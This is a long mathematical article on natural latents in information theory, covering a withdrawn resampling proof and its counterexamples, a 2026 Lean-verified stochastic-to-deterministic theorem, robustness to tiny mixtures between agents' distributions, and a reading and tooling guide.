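In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the second step is invalid. The approximation requires the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1 at every outcome. Adding blanks multiplies both probabilities by p, so it doesn't change their ratio.

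For example, suppose P gives a rare outcome probability z and Q gives it probability z/100. As z shrinks, both distributions approach certainty, but the KL divergence stays near 3.6z nats and twice the squared Hellinger distance stays near 1.6z, so their ratio does not approach 1. If Q gives the outcome probability z/1,000,000 instead, the values are about 12.8z and 2.0z.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the bound itself, in which one outcome has almost all the probability and the error grows more than tenfold. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it to show that the error can grow by an arbitrarily large factor. Numerical optimizers had produced similar cases before, but both teams had at first taken them for rounding errors.

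A simpler example also works. Let X₂ equal 1 with a small probability s. If X₂ = 1, X₁ is a fair coin toss, and otherwise X₁ = 0. Let Λ be a copy of X₁. Its only error is I(Λ;X₁|X₂), which is s bits.

Now resample Λ from X₂. When X₂ = 1, Λ′ is a fresh coin toss, and otherwise it is 0. Someone who sees X₁ = 0 will be almost sure that X₂ = 0 and therefore that Λ′ = 0. But with probability about s/4, X₁ = 0 and Λ′ = 1, and each such surprise costs about log₂(2/s) bits more than it would for someone who also knew X₂. The new error I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) is about

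s·(¼ log₂(1/s) + 0.36) bits.

| Probability s that X₂ = 1 | Error of the resampled latent, as a multiple of the original error |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.9 |
| One in a million | 5.3 |
| One in a trillion | 10.3 |

The multiple grows slowly but without limit. The mediation error was zero for Λ, but for Λ′ it rises to the same size as the new redundancy error, because X₁ and Λ′ are interchangeable here. The theorem assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, but giving the impossible combinations a tiny probability barely changes these figures.

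The result doesn't refute the conjecture, because the original Λ in the example is already deterministic. It only rules out resampling as a way to prove the conjecture.

The second half of the proof also has a gap, because not every Pareto-optimal latent minimizes a useful weighted sum. Take the fair bit X₁ and its copy X₂ with 1% noise, and let Λ be X₂ flipped with probability 0.1. The mediation error is 0.413 bits, and the redundancy errors are 0.025 and 0. Any latent that improved on this would also need a second redundancy error of 0, which would make it a bottleneck encoder of X₂ for the target X₁. Wyner and Ziv's result known as Mrs. Gerber's lemma implies that no such encoder does better, so Λ is Pareto-optimal. Yet both values of Λ occur with each value of X₂, and they give different distributions for X₁. Merging them would leave a constant, with a mediation error of 0.919 bits. The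 only weighted sum that Λ minimizes puts all the weight on the second redundancy error, which is already zero, and the derivative of that sum gives no information about the latent.

### What survived

While trying to repair the proof, Wentworth and Lorell found that the errors of the two redundancy conditions do add up in one sense. Let P be the true joint distribution and define

P₁ = P(x)P(λ|x₁), P₂ = P(x)P(λ|x₂), P₁₂ = P(x)P₁(λ|x₂).

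P₁ and P₂ each force one redundancy condition to hold. P₁₂ forces first one and then the other. The chainability theorem states that

D(P||P₁₂) ≤ D(P||P₁) + D(P||P₂).

For the proof, note that P₂ and P₁₂ both draw λ using x₂ alone, and P₂ uses the true distribution of λ given x₂. The divergence therefore splits exactly:

D(P||P₁₂) = D(P||P₂) + D(P₂||P₁₂).

The last term is the divergence between the distributions that P and P₁ give to the pair (X₂,Λ). Ignoring X₁ cannot increase a divergence, so this term is at most D(P||P₁).

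The theorem does not show that resampling works, because it concerns an average over the original distribution P, while the resampled latent's redundancy error is an average over the distribution that resampling produces. In the example with s = 0.001, forcing the conditions in the same order as before, X₂ first, gives a divergence from P of 0.86s, which is within the limit of s, but the resampled latent's error is 2.85s. Nearly all of that error comes from the combination X₁ = 0 and Λ′ = 1, which never occurs under P. A similar conjecture for arbitrary graphs turned out to be false in numerical tests.

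Another repair changes the measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is the average of their KL divergences to an equal mixture of the two. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved that with this measure, resampling from X₁ leaves errors of at most

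(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε_m)²

for the other redundancy condition and for mediation. Here ε₁ is the original error of the condition that resampling makes exact, ε₂ is that of the other redundancy condition, and ε_m is the mediation error. Both bounds are at most five times the sum of the original errors. In the example, with X₂ in place of X₁, the redundancy error even falls slightly, from 0.31s to 0.28s.

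This theorem about resampling cannot be used in the rest of the theory. The guarantee that Bob's latent determines Alice's requires a bound on an entropy, and that entropy can be large even when the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the total variation distance is small, if the variables have many values.

### The search for a counterexample

Without the proof, the conjecture might have been false. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) looked for a pair of observables where the best deterministic latent has a much larger sum of the three errors than the best stochastic one. The largest ratio they found between the two sums was about 1.82 for two binary observables and about 1.79 for observables with three values each. The second figure is weaker evidence because the optimizer often got stuck in poor local solutions.

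In the worst binary case, X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ differs from it 11% of the time. The observables then share 0.50 bits of information, and each leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the other.

| Latent | Mediation error, bits | Redundancy errors, bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.51 |
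| Noisy report of the common value | 0.07 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.275 |

Only the last latent is random. If the bits agree, it equals their common value 95% of the time, and if they disagree, it is a coin toss. The ratio is 0.50/0.275, or about 1.82. With less noise, copying works well, and with more noise, the observables share so little that a constant works well too. Harwood found that random latents have no advantage when the bits are weakly correlated, which means that they disagree at least a quarter of the time.

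In the third row, the total error is slightly worse than for a copy, but the largest error is half as big. So both the best deterministic latent and the size of the gap between stochastic and deterministic latents depend on whether one counts the sum of the errors or the largest of them.

A constant and the two copies are available for every pair of observables, so the best deterministic total is never more than

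min[ I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁) ].

Harwood and Gillen hoped to finish the proof by showing that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. A reply to their post gives a counterexample. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k fair bits. The first k bits of the two strings are identical, and all the other bits are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but the minimum is k bits. A successful proof has to find structure inside the observables that the three simple latents ignore.

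They also tried to treat a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of its parts' errors. The proof needs an upper bound on that average in terms of the mixture's errors, and the known "reverse Jensen" inequalities gave a factor that grows without limit as some probabilities tend to zero.

### The August 2026 theorem

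On 11 August 2026, about a year after the failed proof, Lorell announced a new one, written in the proof-checking language Lean with the help of large language models. The 2025 post now opens with a notice that one of its steps was invalid, followed by a pointer to the new proof. The theorem says that there is a constant C such that any two observables with finitely many values have a deterministic latent Γ satisfying

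I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C·[ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ]

for every latent Λ. The same Γ works against all of them, and C does not depend on how many values the observables can take.

A proof checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement could still differ from the intended conjecture. Another researcher had already written a formal version of the conjecture without AI, and then used Lorell's files to prove that version too, which is independent evidence that the formal statement is the intended one.

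The first value of C was 1771. Work with Claude Fable reduced it to 698, and further revisions reduced it to 96. Lorell's numerical tests kept giving a worst ratio of about 1.838, close to what Harwood and Gillen had found. A later example raised the lower bound to 1.948, so the early searches had not reached the worst case. The true constant is between 1.948 and 96.

The bounty problem concerned each error separately. If every stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each deterministic error is at most 3Cε. With the current constant, this bound is 288ε, compared with 9ε in the withdrawn proof.

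For Alice and Bob, the theorem upgrades the guarantee for noisy latents. Suppose Alice has a stochastic natural latent whose errors add up to e bits. She can switch to Γ, and if Bob's latent has mediation error μ, then

H(Γ|Λᴮ) ≤ μ + Ce.

Bob can now nearly recover the value of her latent.

Whether the theorem is useful in a given case depends on the size of C. For Carol's coin, the best stochastic total is 0.62 bits, so C = 96 guarantees only a deterministic total of at most 60 bits, while a constant achieves 3.9. The shared information grows by only half a bit each time the batches double in size, so the theorem's bound would not fall below the constant's total until each batch had more than 10³⁶ flips. With C = 2, the bound for batches of 1,000 flips would be about 1.25 bits, which is roughly what the bins achieve.

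Another Lean proof, produced mainly with GPT-5.6, covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. It applies whether any single observable must nearly determine the latent, or it takes all but one of them, or some number in between.

### Why the theorem adds the errors together

One researcher who had worked on the problem disliked the sum. A cleaner theorem would require Γ to mediate at least as well as Λ and bound Γ's redundancy errors by a multiple of Λ's. Claude Opus 5 used the noisy bit to find a counterexample to this version.

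Let X₁ be a fair bit and let X₂ differ from it with probability q. Let Λ reveal X₁ with probability p, decided by an independent coin, and be blank otherwise. Its errors are

mediation: (1 − p)·I(X₁;X₂)

redundancy: p·h(q) and 0.

A constant Γ has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), which is slightly too much for any p above zero, so Γ must vary. But the redundancy errors of any non-constant function of the two bits add up to at least h(q). The four combinations of X₁ and X₂ form a square in which neighbouring corners share the value of one bit. If Γ differs between two neighbours, its entropy given that shared value is h(q). The shared value occurs half the time, so each such side of the square adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy errors. If Γ changes along one side, it must change back along another, so at least two sides contribute. A copy of X₁ attains this minimum.

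The redundancy error therefore rises from p·h(q) to h(q), a factor of 1/p, which grows without bound as p approaches 0. With 1% noise and p = 0.01, Λ has a mediation error of 0.910 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0008 bits. A constant's mediation error is only 0.009 bits higher, but any function whose mediation error is no higher than Λ's has a redundancy error of at least 0.081 bits, about a hundred times Λ's.

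When we add the errors, the constant is allowed again, with a total of 0.919 bits against 0.911 for Λ, a ratio of 1.009. The difference arises because a stochastic latent can choose at random between two deterministic ones and so reach any compromise between their errors, while deterministic latents over finite observables give only a finite set of error combinations. Requiring exactly the same mediation error can narrowly rule out the nearest combination and leave only ones that are far away.

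Allowing Γ a slightly larger mediation error than Λ blocks the counterexample. If Γ's error may exceed Λ's by η bits, a constant Γ qualifies whenever p is at most η/I(X₁;X₂), and the factor in this family is at most I(X₁;X₂)/η. If Γ's error may instead be up to C′ times Λ's, for some C′ above 1, the factor stays below C′/(C′ − 1). Neither calculation proves a general theorem, since other observables might behave worse.

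Another possible strengthening would weight the mediation error by w in both sums. The existing theorem implies a bound of this form with C multiplied by w or 1/w, whichever is larger. Whether a single constant works for every weight is open.

### A proof without an explanation

Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company". Parts of the improved version use the maximal correlation between functions of X₁ and functions of X₂, which also determines when a bottleneck encoder starts to use more labels. But no one has yet extracted a readable argument for why a latent doesn't need noise. Lorell hopes for a constant between 2 and 5. One reason to want it is that a nearly tight proof would probably have to follow the structure of the problem, while a proof that loses a factor of 96 can work without identifying that structure.

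The theorem also gives no practical method for constructing Γ. Since the observables have finitely many values, one could in principle try every function of the pair, but there are 21,147 ways to group the nine combinations when each observable has three values, and more than ten billion ways to group the sixteen when each has four. If the failed proof had worked, it would have suggested a procedure of resampling, optimizing and merging. For Carol's coin, the bins came from knowing that the batches share a bias and that sampling error blurs it. Someone who has only a table of probabilities and a noisy latent that fits it well knows that a deterministic counterpart exists, but has no efficient general method for finding it.

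## What if two agents' distributions agree only approximately?

The translation theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob give every combination of observables exactly the same probability. Real agents learn from different data, so their predictions differ at least slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, June 2024) gives a counterexample in which a small KL divergence between their distributions adds more than a small error to the theorem's bound.

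### A million-bit channel

A channel takes a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. If it works, it copies its input. If it is broken, its output is random and independent of the input. Alice is almost sure that it works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of s = 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Their distributions are

P = (1 − s)·Copy + s·Noise for Alice,

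Q = s·Copy + (1 − s)·Noise for Bob.

Alice and Bob disagree only about whether the output will match the input. Given a match, both consider every string equally likely, and given a mismatch, both consider every mismatched pair equally likely. Apart from the negligible chance that random strings match, the divergence between P and Q is therefore the divergence between two coins with heads probabilities 1 − s and s:

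D(P||Q) = D(Q||P) ≈ (1 − 2s) log₂[(1 − s)/s] ≈ 50 bits.

Alice can use a copy of X₁ as her latent. It mediates exactly and X₁ determines it, so its only error is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X₂:

H(X₁|X₂) ≈ 1,000,000·s + h(s) ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits.

Bob can use a constant as his latent. It has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂) under Q, which is also about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. Each agent's latent is almost perfectly natural under that agent's own distribution, but Alice's contains a million bits about the observables and Bob's contains none.

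With N bits instead of a million, the errors are about sN bits, the divergence is about log₂(1/s) bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If s = 1/N², the errors shrink like 1/N while the divergence grows only like 2 log₂ N. The difference between the latents then grows exponentially with the divergence, so no bound on that difference can be proportional to the divergence.

### How close are the two distributions?

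Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is a large divergence between two predictions. Anyone who sees the channel used once can tell P from Q by checking whether the strings match. The total variation distance is 1 − 2s, close to the maximum of 1. The counterexample therefore doesn't show what happens when two agents give every event nearly the same probability.

In a variant of the example, the channel is idle 99.9% of the time, and both observables are then blank. Alice and Bob agree about this but disagree as before about what happens when someone uses the channel. The total variation distance is now about 0.001 and the KL divergence about 0.05 bits in each direction. A copy of X₁ is still natural for Alice, and a bit that records whether the channel is in use is natural for Bob. The errors of these latents are a thousand times smaller than before, but Alice's latent still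 has 1,000 bits of entropy given Bob's. With rarer use and longer strings, the divergence and the errors can tend to zero while this entropy grows without limit, so no bound on it can depend only on the divergence and the errors.

A bound that also counts the values of Alice's latent does work. Suppose P and Q are within δ in total variation, and Alice's latent has L possible values. Keep her rule for generating the latent from the observables, P(λ|x), but draw the observables from Q. By the continuity bound for conditional entropy, each redundancy error rises by at most δ log(L − 1) + h(δ). Bob's latent has the same mediation error μ as before, because Q is his own distribution. The translation theorem then gives, under Q,

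H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) ≤ μ + r₁ + r₂ + 2δ log(L − 1) + 2h(δ).

In the idle-channel example, X₁ determines Alice's latent under any distribution, so only one redundancy error can grow. The bound is 1,000.01 bits, and the true value is 1,000. If her latent is a single bit, the same δ adds at most 0.023 bits, however many values the observables have. A small disagreement in total variation is therefore harmless when the latent has few values but can be serious when it has very many.

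### Choosing a latent that suits both agents

Alice has other natural latents besides a copy of X₁. Some are almost equivalent to it under P and differ from it only when the strings don't match, which Alice considers almost impossible but Bob expects. For example, a latent could equal the common string when X₁ and X₂ match, and otherwise record only that they don't match.

| Latent | Largest error for Alice, bits | Largest error for Bob, bits |
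|---|---|---|
| Copy of X₁ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000,000 |
| Constant | 1,000,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Common string, or "no match" | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Checking for a match gives both agents a better latent than the ones in the counterexample, and both can compute it the same way. They disagree only about which value it will probably take. This solves the problem for the channel, but it doesn't prove that every pair of agents has such a latent.

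*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposes a general construction based on resampling. For each variable, draw a new value X′ᵢ from the distribution of Xᵢ given all the other variables, and use the collection X′ as the latent. Alice's version of X′ nearly always consists of copies of the strings, and Bob's is nearly always noise. An addition to the post in July 2024 bounds the divergence between the two agents' rules for generating X′ from n variables:

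E_P D(P(X′|X)||Q(X′|X)) ≤ n·D(P||Q).

The proof uses the chain rule. Each agent draws the new values separately, so the left side is a sum with one term per variable. The term for Xᵢ equals D(P||Q) minus the divergence between the two agents' distributions for the other variables, so it is at most D(P||Q). The proof doesn't depend on the later, failed claim that resampling conserves redundancy.

For the channel, the bound is 100 bits instead of a million. It is exact because Alice and Bob agree about each string taken separately, so there is nothing to subtract. No proof can reduce the factor n in the worst case, although the post calls the bound mediocre because of this factor and suggests that a better proof could reduce it a lot. Suppose Alice expects n coin tosses to contain an even number of heads 99% of the time, while Bob thinks the coins are fair and independent. They agree about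 any n − 1 of the tosses, so the left side is exactly n·D(P||Q). Grouping the observables into two or three blocks keeps the factor small.

Even so, 100 bits is a weak guarantee. For the channel, Alice's and Bob's rules almost never produce the same X′ from the same observables. The guarantee that X′ is nearly as natural as the best available latent has been proved only for three or more observables.

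### Latents that stay natural as the weights vary

Alice could also require her latent to remain natural when she changes how much weight she gives each hypothesis. Her distribution is a mixture P = Σ αⱼPⱼ of the hypotheses Pⱼ, and the rule P(λ|x) stays fixed while the weights αⱼ vary. If every error is at most ε for all weights, then every error is also at most ε under each hypothesis alone, because αⱼ = 1 is one choice of weights.

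A copy of X₁ fails this test. If Alice gives the two hypotheses about the channel equal weight, the copy's redundancy error is half a million bits. The latent that checks for a match has errors of at most 1 bit at any weights, since given one string, the only uncertainty about the latent is whether the other string matches.

Testing every choice of weights is demanding, but for redundancy, testing one choice gives some guarantee. The redundancy error under the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors under the separate hypotheses, so if the mixture's error is at most ε, the error under hypothesis j is at most ε/αⱼ. This bound is useful only if αⱼ isn't tiny. For the copy of X₁ and the broken channel, the bound is 2⁵⁰ × 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about a million bits, and the true error is also about a million bits.

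For mediation, the same bound, ε/αⱼ, can fail even if small changes in the weights have no first-order effect on the mediation error. A published proof claims otherwise, but a two-bit example contradicts it. Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ equal X₁ under one hypothesis and its opposite under the other. With equal weights, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so a constant latent has no mediation error. Zero is the lowest possible error, so small changes in the weights have no first-order effect on it. But under either hypothesis alone, the mediation error is 1 bit.

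The first-order condition does imply a weaker bound,

mediation error under Pⱼ ≤ ε + log(1/αⱼ).

To prove the bound, let F be the mixture's factorization over the mediation graph. The condition makes the average of log P/F under Pⱼ the same for every j, and therefore equal to ε. The mediation error under Pⱼ is at most D(Pⱼ||F), which equals ε + D(Pⱼ||P), and D(Pⱼ||P) is at most log(1/αⱼ). In the two-bit example, the bound is exactly 1 bit.

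### One true distribution, or the same data

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also proposes defining naturalness by a single true distribution of the environment. Alice and Bob would both look for latents that are natural under that distribution, as far as they can tell. The theorem would then involve only one distribution, but the agents would still have to judge their latents by their own models. If the channel works, Bob doesn't know that his constant latent leaves a million bits unexplained.

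Bob can find out whether the channel works, though. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole in its argument, but adds that the agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, because their predictions differ. Here one use is enough, because a match is 2^1,000,000 times as likely if the channel works, which outweighs Bob's prior odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 against it. Testing the channel that is idle 99.9% of the time takes about a thousand observations, and disagreements about rarer events could last much longer.

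*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. A shared string mediates between several data strings if, combined with one private string for each, it forms nearly the shortest description of all the data. A shared string is redundant if, for each data string, it and a private string form nearly the shortest description of that data string alone. The post proves that a short program can compute any redundant string from any mediating one.

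The natural shared string is the common value of X₁ and X₂ if they are a matching pair of random strings, and empty if they are unrelated. This is the same choice as the latent that checks for a match. If the agents' priors differ by some number of bits, the errors grow by only that number. One reader objected that this version still assumes that both agents observe the same data. Shortest descriptions are also uncomputable.

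### Measuring closeness differently

A limit on likelihood ratios gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of values. Suppose Bob never gives an outcome more than c times the probability that Alice gives it. H(Λᴬ|X₁) is an average of log 1/P(λ|x₁), which is never negative, so replacing P with Q multiplies the average by at most c. Using Alice's code when the data follow Q can only lengthen the description, so the true conditional entropy under Q is no larger. The same holds for X₂, and therefore

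H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) ≤ μ + c(r₁ + r₂).

If c is 1.1, the redundancy errors grow by at most 10%. For the million-bit channel, c is about 2⁵⁰ and the bound is about 1,000,051 bits, barely above the true value. But likelihood ratios grow quickly with the amount of data. If one agent puts a coin's chance of heads at 0.50 and another puts it at 0.51, their probabilities for a thousand heads in a row differ by a factor of about 400 million.

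Switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence isn't enough to solve the problem. The divergence is close to its maximum for the original channel, but only about 0.001 bits for the mostly idle channel, even though the latents there differ by 1,000 bits. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* leaves open which measure of error is right for natural latents. Changing the measure would also mean reworking the proofs, because, as Wentworth and Lorell note, they rely heavily on KL divergence adding up across the factors of a distribution.

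*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies a related problem in comparing neural networks. Each model represents an input x and a label y as vectors f(x) and g(y), and makes the probability of y given x proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models give identical probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, a linear map converts one model's input vectors into the other's. If the probabilities are only close, this can fail completely.

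Their counterexample builds a second model by permuting the first model's label vectors and moving each input vector so that it keeps the same angle with the vector of its most likely label. As the label vectors grow longer, both models assign probability close to 1 to the same label for each input, and the KL divergence between them tends to zero. The input vectors stay fixed, and no linear map relates one model's input vectors to the other's. The models still rank the unlikely labels differently, but this hardly affects the divergence.

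Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance based on the variation in log-probabilities. If two models are within ε of each other in this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the dimension of the vectors. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, some networks performed about equally well but had very different representations. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer in the new distance and had more similar representations. These results concern linear maps between vectors, not natural latents, but here too, whether a stability theorem holds can depend on the choice of distance.

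### Should a small update change an agent's concepts?

Some readers of the 2024 post questioned whether natural latents ought to be stable under every small update. One gave the example of two rival theories of neural activity. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment could lead researchers to reorganize their whole understanding of the subject, and this change in concepts would be reasonable even though the paper contains far less information than the brain. Another reader expected such sudden changes, like phase transitions, but wanted them to be rare.

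The channel fits this description, because "the channel works" is a short message that should change what Bob thinks the two strings have in common. But the difficulty for translation remains, because Alice and Bob may need to communicate before either receives the message. A third suggestion was that a sensible agent would keep a separate latent for each of the two hypotheses, along with the hypothesis's probability, instead of looking for one latent over the mixture. The latent that checks for a match does nearly this, and it works because the observables together reveal which hypothesis is true.

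It is also unclear how often real disagreements look like the one about the channel. The same discussion mentioned language models trained on somewhat different data, or a model and a person, whose predictions may differ much less extremely.

In replies to readers of their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell said that "we don't have robustness with respect to approximation on the agreement condition", and pointed to the version based on program length as a partial workaround. One reader had said that a general result would mean that if a superintelligence predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its latents would still have to determine people's natural latents for that part. The total variation bound gives this for concepts with few values, provided the two distributions are close. Wentworth and Lorell also expect the problem to arise when an AI system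 starts with the same predictions as its users and then learns more.

The 2026 results on natural latents mostly concern a single distribution. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* describes the loss of exact common information under 1% noise as essentially the tiny-mixtures problem. In both, a rare event changes which latents are natural. But a noisy bit still has a good approximate latent, while in the tiny-mixtures problem Alice and Bob can have excellent approximate latents that don't match. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* noted in July that its Gaussian methods could not reach "tiny-mixtures territory", which it described as the remaining hard case for replacing noisy latents with deterministic ones. The August theorem covers that case for finite observables, but it also assumes one distribution, so Alice and Bob still have to agree on their predictions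 before they can use it to translate.

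## What should one read, and in what order?

One can check the proofs about natural latents after reading one textbook chapter and one paper. Proving new bounds requires reading several books, and which books depends on how one measures the error.

### A short route to checking the proofs

The prerequisites are discrete probability, logarithms and some practice with conditional distributions.

Chapter 2 of *Elements of Information Theory* by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas is the place to start. It covers entropy, KL divergence, mutual information, the chain rules, data processing, sufficient statistics and Fano's inequality, and most of the proofs take only a few lines. The book is weaker on approximation. For a variable with many values, its continuity bound for entropy is about twice the best possible bound.

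Polyanskiy and Wu cover the same basics in their first three chapters, but for continuous as well as discrete variables, which makes the early proofs slower to read. Their book is better for anyone who plans to go further. MIT's free *Lecture Notes* from 2016 are a shorter alternative, with conditional independence in section 2.4 and sufficient statistics in section 3.1.

The September 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell comes next. Its main proof, in appendix C, is a sequence of diagrams, so it helps to read the graph rules in appendix A and the dangly bit lemma in appendix B first. A good next step is to prove the theorem again using only the chain rule. The short script in appendix D for the example of Carol's coin should print 0.058 bits.

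When reading a proof, it helps to check at each step which distribution the average is over and whether any approximation used holds for every distribution the theorem covers. The withdrawn proof of August 2025 is good practice because its error is using an approximation outside the range where it holds.

### A longer route to new bounds

This route also requires real analysis, convexity and linear programming duality. The part on statistical experiments needs some measure theory.

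The first book to read is Polyanskiy and Wu. Chapters 2 and 3 cover divergence and mutual information, chapter 4 covers continuity, chapter 7 covers total variation and Hellinger distance, and chapter 33 covers strong data processing. Chapter 28 introduces decision theory. The book has more than 210 exercises, but the solutions manual is for instructors. A prepublication draft from November 2023 is free for personal use. It has no chapter on comparing experiments or on common information, so readers will need other books for those topics.

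Raymond Yeung's *Information Theory and Network Coding* (2008) is a good first book on information inequalities. Yeung treats the joint entropies of n variables as a point in space and asks which points come from actual distributions. This makes it much easier to see why some exact implications still hold approximately under small errors and others do not. The book has little on total variation or decisions. Chapter 3 of Csiszár and Körner's *Information Theory*, on the formal properties of Shannon's measures, is a good next step. It is terse and leaves useful results as problems, including the double Markov property. Chapter 15, on entropy and image sizes, is much harder and can wait until it is needed.

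Mariucci's notes are the place to start on Le Cam deficiency. Section 3 collects standard ways to bound the Le Cam distance, and section 5 works through one long equivalence proof. To stay short, the notes cover only models where ordinary randomizations are enough. Le Cam and Yang's *Asymptotics in Statistics* goes further into large samples. Torgersen's *Comparison of Statistical Experiments* is the most detailed of the three and works better as a reference than as a first book.

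Tan's 88 slides on common information assume knowledge of Cover and Thomas and cover only discrete variables. They only sketch the proofs, and Yu and Tan's monograph gives more detail. The part on nonnegative matrix factorization is relevant to natural latents because writing a probability table as a sum of k nonnegative products of a column and a row is the same as finding an exact mediator with k values.

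Natural latents are worth returning to last, alongside Kenig and Suciu's paper and Kaced and Romashchenko's. The two papers help one judge whether a conjectured bound is plausible before spending weeks on it.

### Provers for entropy inequalities

Many proofs in this subject add up inequalities of the form I(A;B|C) ≥ 0. A computer can search for such a sum by linear programming. Yeung and Ying-On Yan's ITIP was the first program to do this, and Xitip, minitip, AITIP and PSITIP followed. The IEEE Information Theory Society's *Software* page lists several of them.

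The user types in an inequality and any constraints, such as a conditional independence. If the program finds a suitable combination, the inequality holds for every discrete distribution that satisfies the constraints. The combination's coefficients come from a numerical solver, so they are worth turning into a written proof. *Extracting analytic proofs from numerically solved Shannon-type Inequalities* (Gattegno and Permuter, 2017) gives an algorithm for this.

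One can also use a prover to find the constant in an error bound, by replacing each exact premise with its error, multiplying the sum of the errors by λ, and lowering λ until the proof fails. The smallest λ that works is the best factor that Shannon's inequalities can give.

When minitip prints "FALSE", Shannon's inequalities do not prove the claim, but it may still be true. With at most three variables and no constraints, "FALSE" does mean that the claim is false, because every valid inequality is then a combination of Shannon's, as Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger (2011) recall in *Non-Shannon Information Inequalities in Four Random Variables*. But Zhang and Yeung found a valid inequality in four variables that no such combination proves. PSITIP can prove it by adding a fifth variable, a copy of one of the four that keeps its joint distribution with two of the others.

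The computation this method requires grows quickly with the number of variables. For n variables there are n + n(n − 1)·2ⁿ⁻³ basic inequalities, which is 28 for four variables, 11,530 for ten and 860,175 for fifteen. Wong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models*, gave PSITIP five minutes per problem. It solved every problem labelled as having 10 or 11 variables and none labelled as having 12 or more. A small language model that proposed one proof step at a time, with a symbolic check on each, solved 51 of the 60 problems. But the problems labelled as having 11 to 15 variables were ten-variable problems with new labels, so the result provides little evidence about problems that really involve 15. The two-observable theorem about natural latents has only four variables, which all these programs can easily handle.

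### Computing with particular distributions

The Python library dit computes entropies, divergences and common information for small discrete distributions. For example, it gives 0.1887 bits for the KL divergence from a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads to a fair one. Such calculations can refute a general bound by producing a counterexample, but they can't prove the bound, however many cases satisfy it.

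Computing common information needs extra care. dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information* page works through a six-outcome distribution whose common information is 1.5 bits. Unless the user restricts the sample space to those six outcomes, the program also includes the impossible combinations, and the common part becomes trivial. Rounding can cause the same problem in one's own code, because replacing a zero with 10⁻¹⁷ can join two blocks of the table.

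Computing small errors accurately also takes more digits than usual. In the four-variable counterexample with premise error 2.9ε², setting ε = 10⁻⁸ gives a premise error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits. A program that computes this by subtracting entropies of ordinary size in standard 16-digit arithmetic can return zero, a negative number or several times the right answer. Repeating the calculation with 50 digits, for instance with Python's mpmath, usually shows whether a suspicious result is real. Interval arithmetic gives guaranteed upper and lower limits.

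The formula for Carol's coin contains 2001!, which is too large for standard arithmetic, so Wentworth and Lorell add logarithms instead of multiplying the factors. Their script also checks that the probabilities sum to 1, which would catch many mistakes.

### What Lean covers

Lean can check arguments that linear programming cannot express, such as limits, existence claims and bounds for alphabets of every size, but its coverage of information theory is still patchy.

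Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines KL divergence for general measures. In February 2026, a contributor, Rémy Degenne, said that Mathlib still lacked the chain rule and the data processing inequality, in reply to a question about how to define entropy in Augusto (2026), *generic shannon entropy formalization mathlib4*. By April, Mathlib's *Chain rule for the Kullback-Leibler divergence* had added the chain rule, except for the version that averages the divergence over the values of the first variable.

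Other projects cover more:

- PFR's *Entropy and conditional entropy* has entropy, mutual information and chain rules for variables with finitely many values. It is probably the best starting point for work on discrete latents.
- *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes a separate project with a proof of data processing for a whole class of divergences.
- zetesis-puremath's *Blueprint* includes Pinsker's inequality and states which convention it uses for total variation.
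- Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, add rate–distortion theory, the study of lossy compression, for finite alphabets.

These libraries use different definitions, so combining them takes work. Yan and colleagues also find that long AI-generated Lean proofs are hard to reuse, and that current models usually start each new proof from scratch.

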